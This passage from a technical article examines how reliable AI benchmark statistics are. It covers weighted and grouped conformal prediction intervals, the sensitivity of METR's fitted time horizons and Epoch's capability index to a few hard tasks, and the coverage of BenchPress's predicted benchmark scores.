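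Even a sample of new items gives only a rough estimate of the distance. If an evaluator has 200 old residuals and 20 new ones from the same distribution, the true Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is zero, but the observed distance would average roughly 0.2. With 200 new residuals, it would still average about 0.08. Total variation distance is even harder to estimate, because two samples of continuous values share no values, so the observed distance between them is always 1. An evaluator who wants to use the theorem therefore needs some reason other than the scores to believe that the distances are small.

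### Fixed weights for similar or recent points

If some old points resemble the new one more than others do, the evaluator can rely on them more. In Barber and colleagues' method, each old point has a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the new point has a weight of 1. The evaluator sorts the residuals and takes as the cutoff the one at which the running total of weights reaches a share 1 − α of the whole, with the new point's own weight counted as an infinitely large residual. The loss of coverage is then at most

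(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1)

The same weights work for jackknife+, with the coverage loss again subtracted from 1 − 2α. The evaluator has to choose them without looking at the data. If the data are exchangeable, weighting doesn't lower the guaranteed coverage, whatever the weights. Weights chosen from the data also change the distances. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) notes that these altered distances can't be computed from a single series.

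For data that change over time, a natural choice is to multiply a point's weight by a factor ρ < 1 for each step into the past. If the new point's distance from an old one grows by at most ε per step, the coverage loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). If the data changed abruptly k points ago, the loss is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, this second bound is 37 percentage points when 100 observations have arrived since the change, and 5 when 300 have.

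A smaller ρ discounts old data faster but reduces the effective sample size. For a 90% interval to be finite, the old points' weights, rather than their number, must now add up to at least 9. Suppose an evaluator has scores for 30 AI models in order of release. With ρ = 0.9, the weights add up to only 8.6, so the interval is infinite. With ρ = 0.95, they add up to 14.9, so it is finite. But if models changed abruptly 15 releases ago, coverage could still fall by as much as 30 percentage points, compared with 48 without weights.

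The method also lets the evaluator fit the predictor with more emphasis on recent points, which would invalidate the ordinary guarantees. To preserve the guarantee, the evaluator picks a point at random according to the weights and swaps its date with the new point's before fitting.

Barber and colleagues tested weighting on two real data sets with a 90% coverage target. They first predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states at 3,444 successive times, with ρ = 0.99. They then used 1,119 US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic presidential vote changed between 2016 and 2020 in 1,957 other counties, giving more weight to counties whose 2016 demographics were closer to those of the county being predicted.

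| Method (full conformal, least squares) | Electricity coverage | Electricity interval width | Election coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 85.2% | 0.565 | 74.3% |
| Weighted intervals | 89.0% | 0.606 | 82.0% |
| Weighted intervals and weighted fit | 89.3% | 0.527 | 84.0% |

On the electricity data, weighting the intervals restored most of the lost coverage and made them 7% wider. Weighting the fit as well made the predictions more accurate, and the intervals became narrower than the unweighted ones. When the researchers shuffled the time points to make them exchangeable, all three methods had about 90% coverage, and weighting widened the intervals by only 2% to 4%.

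The election data are more like a test suite built from a few sources, because the old and new points come from different places. Weighting recovered only half to three fifths of the coverage lost on these data. This is good evidence that sensible weights help, but an evaluator can't assume they will restore the target coverage.

### Likelihood-ratio weights for a known change in mix

An evaluator who knows exactly how the mix of items will change can avoid the coverage gap by weighting the items. This assumes covariate shift, meaning that the features of the items change but the distribution of scores for items with given features doesn't. Each item's weight is a likelihood ratio, which is how common its features are among future items divided by how common they are in the suite. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this weighting for conformal prediction in 2019.

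*JAWS* (Prinster, Liu and Saria, 2022) extended likelihood-ratio weighting to jackknife+. Its method, JAW, has coverage of at least 1 − 2α under covariate shift, the same bound jackknife+ has for exchangeable data. The proof repeats the jackknife+ tournament but counts points by weight. Points that lose too many comparisons hold at most 2α of the total weight, and if the likelihood ratios are correct, the new point has at most a 2α chance of being one of them. A variant, JAWA, needs less computation because it approximates the leave-one-out fits, but its guarantee holds only in a limit, such as an infinitely large sample.

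The ratios are easiest to find when items fall into a few known groups. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, give each group a total weight equal to its share of future items, qₖ, and divide it equally among the group's nₖ items in the suite. For split conformal prediction, coverage is then at least

1 − α − the largest value of qₖ/nₖ

Suppose 200 independent items have roughly the difficulty mix of SWE-bench Verified, with 78 tasks that take an engineer under 15 minutes, 104 that take up to an hour and 18 that take longer. But future tasks will be split equally between the three groups. Each long task then has a weight of 1/54, and each short task 1/234. A nominal 90% interval loses at most 1.9 points of coverage, so its guaranteed coverage is 88.1%.

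The uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, which Leslie Kish defined in 1965 as

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 115, so according to *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the 200 items estimate the cutoff about as precisely as 115 equally weighted ones. Coverage therefore varies more from one data set to another, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points instead of 2.1, though the interval isn't necessarily wider on average. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proves that, apart from a constant factor, no method that sets a cutoff on the errors can avoid this extra variation in coverage for every distribution. Coverage can vary even more if the largest errors are concentrated among the heavily weighted items, which is plausible here because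 long tasks may be the hardest to predict.

The evaluator can estimate the future mix from m future tasks, sorted by group but not yet attempted. Bhattacharyya and Barber show that using this estimate lowers coverage by at most a further 1/(m + 1). With 99 user requests sorted by expected length, the further loss would be at most one percentage point. But weighting can't make up for missing groups. If more than 10% of future tasks belong to groups with no items in the suite, the 90% interval is infinite.

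The harder condition to meet is that items within each group must come from the same distribution as future items in that group. If the suite's long tasks are all clearly described bugs in popular Python projects, they may poorly represent long tasks elsewhere, and weighting by length won't correct this.

With many features, the evaluator usually has to estimate the ratios. Bhattacharyya and Barber cite a bound by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès, in which the coverage loss is at most half the average error in the weights, when the weights are scaled to average 1. An average error of 0.2 could reduce coverage by 10 percentage points. In *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026), estimated weights give full coverage for the future distribution they imply, and any further loss is limited by the total variation distance between that distribution and the real one. The evaluator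 again needs to know a distance that is hard to measure.

### Leaving out whole groups

Another problem with the running example is that its 200 items come from 20 sources. In the extreme case where all items from the same source have the same error, swapping the new item with an old one would put an obvious outlier in the old item's source. Each dᵢ would then be 1, and the coverage-gap theorem would give no coverage guarantee.

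Actual coverage depends on the number of sources. With 20 exchangeable sources of ten items, the 181st smallest residual is the 19th smallest source error, and a new source falls at or below it with probability 19/21, or 90.5%. With four sources of 50 items, the 181st smallest residual is the largest source error, and coverage is 4/5, or 80%. Against a 90% target, ignoring the grouping would lose no coverage with 20 sources and 10 points with four.

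*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives a coverage guarantee of at least 1 − α for an item from a new group. It assumes that the groups, including their sizes, are exchangeable and that the items within each group are exchangeable. Its method, hierarchical conformal prediction, fits a predictor on some of the groups and computes residuals on the other K. Each of these K groups gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its items. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to the new group, whose errors could be arbitrarily large.

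Lee and colleagues also describe a jackknife+ version that leaves out one whole group at a time, so every group contributes to both the fits and the residuals. It guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α. Leaving out single items would make the residuals too small, because the predictor would have been fitted to other items from the same group.

The weight reserved for the new group limits the target to K/(K + 1). Above that level, the interval is infinite.

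| Groups supplying residuals | Example | Highest target with a finite interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Domains in MMLU | 80.0% |
| 12 | Repositories in SWE-bench Verified | 92.3% |
| 17 | Experts who wrote ExpertCrowd-SWE | 94.4% |
| 20 | Sources in the running example | 95.2% |
| 57 | Subjects in MMLU | 98.3% |

With four groups, an interval can't be finite at a nominal level above 80%, however many items the groups contain. With 20 or 57 groups, a nominal 95% interval can be finite. Guaranteeing 95% coverage from the 1 − 2α theorem requires at least 39 groups, just as it requires at least 39 data points when the data aren't grouped.

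Grouping also widens the interval. If all 20 sources in the running example supply residuals, the cutoff for a 90% interval moves from the 181st smallest residual to the 189th. For normally distributed errors, this makes the interval about 14% wider. At 95%, the cutoff moves from the 191st to the largest of the 200 residuals. The interval is then roughly 50% wider and depends on a single item.

In simulations with an 80% coverage target, Lee and colleagues used half the groups for fitting and half for residuals. With 20 groups of two items, coverage was 85.5% and the average width was 5.42. With 100 groups of five, coverage was 81.3% and the width was 3.84. They also tested a simpler method that picks one item at random from each group and treats these items as exchangeable. With 20 groups, it had 81.8% coverage and a width of 4.82, but its performance varied more between data sets because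 it discards most of the residuals.

These guarantees are averages over groups, so coverage can be poor for some groups, which matters to a company whose tasks all come from one codebase. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) addresses this with a version of jackknife-minmax that leaves out whole groups. It takes the 1 − α quantile of the errors within each omitted group, then a high quantile of those values across groups. The resulting interval covers at least a fraction 1 − α of a new group's items with probability at least 1 − δ. With four groups, δ can't be below 20%.

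Leaving out whole groups accounts for correlation within them, but not for how they were chosen. To predict scores on a private codebase, an evaluator could give more weight to the SWE-bench Verified repositories that most resemble it. But the twelve repositories' weights would have to add up to at least 9 for a finite 90% interval, so the evaluator could remove little weight from the others.

### What an evaluator needs to know to choose weights

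Barber and colleagues argue that qualitative knowledge is usually enough to choose fixed weights. An evaluator who expects gradual change can give older data less weight without knowing the exact rate of change. How to choose the best weights is still an open question.

An evaluator can set weights for a test suite using information such as each task's date, repository, programming language and estimated human completion time. This information is available before any model runs, so the evaluator doesn't need to look at the scores. Trying several sets of weights and keeping the one that gives the narrowest interval would invalidate the coverage guarantee.

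Likelihood-ratio weights require more, because the evaluator must know the mix of future tasks and have reason to think the recorded features capture every difference that affects scores. Dates and repositories alone are unlikely to capture them all. When the main concern is that tasks share sources, the evaluator needs to know which source each task came from and how the builders chose the sources.

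An evaluator who lacks this knowledge can collect a few new tasks from the population of interest. If the predictor is fitted only to the old suite, nine independent new tasks are enough for a finite 90% split conformal interval with its full coverage guarantee. The guarantee holds however much the old suite differs from the new tasks, but a poor match will make the errors large. With nine tasks, the largest error sets the width, so the interval may be much wider than one based on 200 items. If the new tasks share sources, the evaluator needs nine new sources instead of nine tasks.

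## Capability scales that depend on a few hard tasks

Removing one of n items can't change a plain accuracy score by more than 1/n. Some of the best-known measures of AI progress have no such limit, because evaluators fit a curve to the results and report a point on it. A few hard tasks can then determine where that point lies, even if the suite contains hundreds of easier ones. The main example is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete half the time.

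### How METR fits a time horizon

A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, not the AI model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those. Each AI model typically attempts each task six to eight times.

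METR (2026) sets out the curve in a research note on its modelling assumptions. If p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, then

log(p/(1 − p)) = β × (log h − log t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%. The curve therefore crosses 50% at t = h, the 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

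METR chooses h and β separately for each AI model to make the observed successes and failures as probable as possible. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, which stops large families from dominating the fit.

An AI model with a 50% success rate at some task length may consistently pass some tasks of that length and consistently fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed another third. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all model-task pairs had the same result on every run, whereas the fitted success rates would imply about 60% if the runs were independent. Repeating the same tasks therefore adds little information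 about new ones, as Zhou and colleagues also found for coding problems.

METR computes its 95% intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap:

1. Draw task families with replacement.
2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks with replacement.
3. For each chosen task, draw runs with replacement.
4. Recompute the weights, refit the curve and record the horizon.

The interval is the middle 95% of the recorded horizons. It is meant to cover the model's horizon on a population of tasks like these, not on this fixed suite. Resampling whole families accounts for the correlation between tasks in the same family, which an item bootstrap would miss. But like other percentile bootstraps, this one has no coverage guarantee in small samples, and the sample of long tasks is small.

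### One long task can move the horizon by hundreds of hours

Suppose a suite has 30 tasks that take a person one hour and five that take 16 hours, with every task from a different family. A model attempts each task once and passes 27 of the short tasks and three of the long ones. With only two task lengths, the curve can match both success rates exactly, so the horizon is easy to calculate.

The log-odds are log 9 = 2.20 at one hour and log 1.5 = 0.41 at 16 hours. They fall by 1.79 over four doublings of task length, or 0.45 per doubling. At that rate, they reach zero 4.9 doublings above one hour. The horizon is therefore 30 hours, almost twice the length of the longest task.

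| Tasks in the fit | Average success rate | Fitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 85.7% | 30 hours |
| Without one short task the model passed | 85.3% | 30 hours |
| Without one short task the model failed | 88.2% | 27 hours |
| Without one long task the model passed | 85.3% | 16 hours |
| Without one long task the model failed | 88.2% | 256 hours |

Omitting a failure on a short task changes the average success rate by the same amount as omitting one on a long task, but the horizon falls by 3 hours in the first case and rises by 226 hours in the second. Without the long-task failure, the success rate on long tasks is 75%, so the log-odds fall by only 0.27 per doubling of task length and take eight doublings to reach zero. A small change in success rates moves the point where the curve crosses 50% further when the curve is shallower.

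If the model had passed all five long tasks, the best-fitting curve would never fall to 50%, and there would be no finite horizon. The fitted horizon therefore has no general stability guarantee like the one for an average. Soloff and colleagues' theorem on bagging doesn't apply, because it requires predictions within a fixed range.

The same sensitivity widens the bootstrap interval. If a resample draws five long tasks from the original five, the chance that all five are passes is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A resample that includes no failed long task has no finite horizon. Because this happens in more than 2.5% of such resamples, the 95% interval has no finite upper end.

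### Wider intervals near the end of the suite

METR's intervals have widened as models have approached the longest tasks. The first four rows below are estimates from January 2026. The last is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which Cotra, a member of METR's staff, wrote in March 2026.

| AI model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
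| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none over 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore more than twice as long as any task the model attempted. Cotra attributes the wide interval to the suite being nearly saturated and doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

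Adding long tasks narrows the error bars. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. But when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the larger suite.

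A further METR update in November 2026 added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

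*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how much a fitted horizon can depend on missing long tasks. It uses a different suite, in which the model answers without first writing out its reasoning. The initial fit gave a horizon of 150 minutes, but the suite had few long tasks to show where the model would fail. The analysis then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed the model would score zero on all of them. The horizon fell to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour that is credible only to the extent that the assumed zeros are.

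Wide intervals also make it hard to rank the leading models. In April 2026, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicted that METR's data would show no significant difference between Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6. But METR bootstraps each model independently. A paired comparison would use the same resampled families and tasks for both models and record the ratio of their horizons. This might detect differences that the separate intervals miss, but it couldn't distinguish two models that both pass nearly every task.

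### What happens when METR drops or changes tasks

METR has published several analyses that change which tasks are in the fit. In one, it excluded the 34 tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The main reason was the model's high scores on the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a public set of machine-learning research tasks. Removing five tasks from 228 could change a plain average by at most 2.2 percentage points. METR considered the scores legitimate. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorised them. The more likely explanation is that Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation tasks like these, and that these few tasks had a large influence on its horizon.

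Short tasks can also affect the horizon. When METR changed every failure of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing a short failure also lowered the horizon in the worked example. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR's change almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours.

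When METR replaced its old task suite with Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR says the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals, but the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the horizon fell from 165 days to 131.

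METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it describes as a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. If so, the old and new tasks aren't exchangeable, and the two suites estimate slightly different quantities. A bootstrap of the old suite can't account for this because it only resamples the old tasks.

METR also compared different curves by leaving out each task family in turn, refitting each curve and predicting the model's results on the omitted family. The version where all AI models share one slope predicted best, which suggests that the noise added by estimating a separate slope for each model outweighs the benefit.

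None of these analyses provides a coverage guarantee. Dropping the public tasks shows how much that omission moves an estimate. Leaving out families measures prediction error, but METR doesn't turn those errors into an interval. An evaluator could do so with the version of jackknife+ that leaves out whole groups, but the interval would be for the success rate on a task from a new family. It wouldn't apply to the horizon, which is a property of the fitted curve and can't be observed on any single task.

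### Whether the curve and the task lengths are right

The bootstrap assumes that the curve has the right form. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this form fitted Claude 3.7 Sonnet badly. The model passed almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and none lasting two to four, yet its fitted horizon was 59 minutes. Its failures on the longer tasks pulled the curve below its observed success rate on the shorter ones. The post also objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from only 14 samples.

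METR tried about ten alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and curves with no fixed formula. For recent models, reasonable choices lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The results generally stayed within the published intervals, but those intervals are wide. METR had also found a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty that made all the curves too shallow. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

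Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI models rises with the time it takes humans. They fitted one flexible curve for all 26 AI models, using the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases.

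In this flat region, a small change in success rates can change the horizon a lot, which may partly explain the large drop for GPT-4 when the suite changed. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes lie outside METR's 95% intervals. Their curves also predicted results on omitted families better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they used. This is good evidence about the curve's shape for short tasks. For tasks longer than those in the suite, they warn that the curve could become flat or steep again, and the existing data can't be used to tell which.

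METR's bootstrap also omits error in the human task times. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates on average, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR tested this by adding more noise to the task lengths and extrapolating back to estimate the horizon without noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by roughly 25% to 40% with METR's standard curve, though METR considers the size of the effect very uncertain. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

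*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, the opposite direction from METR's correction. The net bias is therefore unclear from the two analyses.

The growth trend was steadier, with doubling times changing by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor has no effect on the doubling time, so the trend can be more reliable than any single horizon. But an error that grows with task length would affect the doubling time, for example if METR recruited stronger professionals for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data.

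### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes an index that depends on whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Ho and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Benchmarks tend to become too easy within a few years, so evaluators rarely have results for old and new models on the same ones. The index links them through models that share some benchmarks. If model m has ability C and benchmark b has difficulty D and slope a, the predicted score is

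1/(1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fit jointly estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope from a table with many missing scores.

The abilities have no natural unit. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes, so the developers must fix the scale by convention, for example by assigning values to two reference models. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as the main difference from METR's approach. The index can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to an outside measure such as human time, but its values are harder to interpret.

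For the strongest models, the ability estimate depends mainly on the few benchmarks where they still score well below 100%. Suppose a model scores 98% on an easy benchmark with difficulty 0 and 60% on a hard one with difficulty 3.5, and both slopes are 1. Both scores imply an ability of about 3.9. A change of one percentage point in the hard benchmark score would move the implied ability to 3.86 or 3.95, while the same change in the easy benchmark score would move it to 3.48 or 4.60.

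If the evaluator removes the hard benchmark, the model's position depends on a score that a few errors in the answer key could change. The new estimate might be close to the old one, as it is here, but would be much less precise. Removing an easy benchmark would barely affect this model's estimate.

Removing a benchmark can also affect models that never attempted it. The difficulties of the remaining benchmarks must be estimated again, and if a reference model's estimated capability changes, the whole scale shifts. In the extreme case, the removed benchmark was the only link between a group of old models and a group of new ones. The evaluator could then shift all the new models and their benchmarks up or down together without changing any predicted score, so the data would no longer determine how far apart the two groups are.

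An interval for an index value also depends on what the evaluator resamples. Resampling questions within each benchmark leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks, so the evaluator should resample whole benchmarks if the interval is meant to describe ability more generally. If only two of 40 benchmarks are hard enough to challenge the best model, about 13% of resamples would contain neither. The interval for that model would then depend heavily on how the fit handles nearly perfect scores. Resampling benchmarks also treats the 40 like a random sample of some wider population, although people choose benchmarks partly because they separate current models.

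### What a step on the scale means

Both scales address the problem that accuracy on any one suite stops being informative once models pass nearly all of its tasks. Cotra considers METR's approach the most useful way to make benchmark performance intuitive. "Two hours of expert work" is easier to picture than "71%", and the units stay the same when the suite changes.

METR warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any eight hours of a professional's work. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people timed on them, like new employees, had little background knowledge of the project. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

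METR also doesn't report horizons at 99% reliability. METR (2026) estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks capped every model's success rate at 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

A more basic objection is that equal steps on these scales needn't be equal improvements. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about how fast AI is improving need a scale on which each unit is the same increase in ability, and that no existing measure does this. The flat region between 2 and 30 minutes is an example for time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the estimated abilities when the conversion to human time is in doubt. After rescaling, their estimated abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons, so METR's chart may be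 a good record of relative ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

The conversion to hours is weakest for tasks outside the suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examined estimates that use Epoch AI's index to predict METR horizons. At 80% reliability, those estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of this difference could come from the tasks, since internal research is messier than a benchmark. Both scales may still have ranked the models correctly, but an interval computed from METR's tasks does not account for this kind of difference.

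Epoch AI staff found a similar limit when they tested six models on real tasks from their work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

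## Prediction intervals for benchmark scores that were never measured

Unlike a time horizon, a benchmark score is observable, so someone can check a predicted interval by running the benchmark. Conformal and leave-one-out methods therefore apply directly when each data point is a whole score. Predicting scores would also save money, since developers now report 40 or more for some new models. Researchers who measured the coverage of these intervals found it close to the target for randomly held-out scores but sometimes far below it for newer models or different data.

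### How BenchPress fills in missing scores

Yuchen Zeng and Dimitris Papailiopoulos developed BenchPress, which predicts missing benchmark scores in four steps, in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, merged near-duplicates, and kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. Their table, from May 2026, has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23.3%).

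1. Convert each percentage score s to its log-odds, log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100.
2. Rescale each benchmark's values to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Fit the formula below to the known cells.
4. Reverse the first two steps to get predictions on the original scale.

For model m and benchmark b, the formula is

predicted value = overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

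The model offset is the distance of the model's average from the overall mean, and the benchmark offset is the distance of the benchmark's average from that mean. The values u₁ and u₂ belong to the model, and v₁ and v₂ belong to the benchmark. Their products, u₁v₁ and u₂v₂, allow for a model doing unusually well on some kinds of benchmark and unusually badly on others. The fit is called rank 2 because it has two of these products. It alternates between solving for the u values with the v values fixed and solving for the v values with the u values fixed, with a penalty on large values.

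In a separate test of similar fits, those with two products predicted hidden scores better than those with one product or more than two. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that two factors explained over 90% of the variation between models in blocks of the table with no missing cells. This second finding is weaker evidence because the blocks were small. The block with the most benchmarks had 13, but only six models.

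To test BenchPress, the researchers repeatedly hid a random part of each model's known scores and predicted them. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points when using each benchmark's average as the prediction. On an August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points.

These are errors in predicting reported scores. The table mixes results from different testing software, prompts and settings, and changing the software alone can shift a score by more than 5 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore describe a BenchPress prediction as an extrapolation of the public record, not a forecast of what a controlled test would find.

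### How BenchPress builds its intervals

Some cells are much easier to predict than others, so BenchPress uses a separate small neural network to estimate the size of the error in each cell. The network's inputs measure how much BenchPress's prediction differs from those of other reasonable methods and how much evidence the table contains. This evidence includes the number of known scores for the model and the benchmark, and how closely the most similar model and benchmark track them. The network outputs a risk r for each cell.

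The researchers then use conformal prediction with rescaled residuals. They divide the absolute error for each hidden score by its predicted risk and find the 90th percentile of these ratios, q. The 90% interval for another cell is its predicted score plus or minus q × r, where r is the cell's predicted risk. If q were 2.5, a cell with a risk of 4 would have an interval of ±10 points, and one with a risk of 8 would have ±20.

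The reported widths are 19.6 points for 80% intervals, 27.0 for 90% and 35.4 for 95%. A typical 90% interval around a prediction of 70 would run from about 56 to 84. Intervals this wide can distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but not close competitors from each other.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't report what coverage these intervals achieved, and the intervals may be too narrow for scores that are really missing. To calculate the widths for each batch of hidden scores, they trained the risk model on the other 29 batches. But the 30 batches come from ten random splits of the same table, so a score in one batch is usually hidden in several others too. They don't mention removing these repeats. If the repeats stayed in, the risk model had already learned from errors on the same scores whose widths it was setting.

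### Measured coverage with 5 to 20 known scores

The researchers did measure coverage in a second experiment, with 80% intervals. They chose the 23 benchmarks that had scores for at least 30 models and hid ten scores on each. For each benchmark, they revealed between 5 and 20 other models' scores and left the scores on other benchmarks visible. Errors on the other 22 benchmarks determined the width of each interval.

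| Other models' scores known on the benchmark | Median error | Coverage | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 points | 79.9% | 32.3 points |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 79.8% | 25.3 points |
| 15 | 4.9 points | 80.0% | 23.3 points |
| 20 | 4.7 points | 79.8% | 23.0 points |

Going from 5 known scores to 15 made the intervals 28% narrower, but five more made almost no difference.

Simple arithmetic makes an average coverage close to 80% almost inevitable, even though the result looks excellent. By definition, 80% of all the errors lie below their 80th percentile, and leaving out one benchmark barely moves that percentile because each benchmark supplies only one in 23 of the hidden scores. As long as each cell's error and risk stay the same throughout the calculation, average coverage must be between about 77% and 81%, whatever the errors are.

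Average coverage would be 78% if the intervals contained every score on 18 of the 23 benchmarks and none on the other five. Coverage on each benchmark would therefore be more useful than the average to someone predicting scores on a new benchmark. For the same reason, even a reported average of 90% for the 90% intervals would have been weak evidence that they would work on a new benchmark.

### Which scores have to be exchangeable

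BenchPress's random tests meet the exchangeability condition because the researchers hid a random selection of the reported scores. But users want to predict scores that nobody has reported, and those scores are not missing at random.

Popular models on popular benchmarks are overrepresented in the table, and evaluators often test new models on different benchmarks from those used for older models. Developers also choose which results to publish. They supplied either about half of the scores or about four fifths (the paper gives both figures). If a developer leaves out a benchmark because its model did badly, the true score will tend to be lower than BenchPress predicts.

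Missing cells are also more common where there is less evidence. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a median error of 4.9 points with no minimum number of scores per benchmark, 4.6 with a minimum of eight, and 3.8 with a minimum of 16. At the 16-score minimum, nearly half of the remaining cells were filled. The risk model can widen intervals for cells with little evidence, but it learns how much to widen them only from cells with reported scores.

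For a new model, the relevant data points are whole models. If BenchPress overestimates a model's general ability, it will probably overestimate many of that model's scores. The 2,604 cells therefore provide at most 84 independent examples of BenchPress's error on a model, and probably fewer, because many of the models are closely related. OpenAI alone made 20 of the 84, including GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano.

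The researchers tested how much BenchPress relies on such resemblance. Errors increased significantly when they removed all models whose scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with the target model's. Removing all other models from the target model's developer had no significant effect at the 1% level they used. Similar scores therefore seem to matter more than a shared developer.

Someone predicting the scores of a new developer's first model might want to treat developers as the exchangeable units, but the table has only 13. Under Lee and colleagues' method for grouped data, the highest coverage target that gives a finite interval would be 13/14, or 92.9%, so a 95% interval would be infinite.

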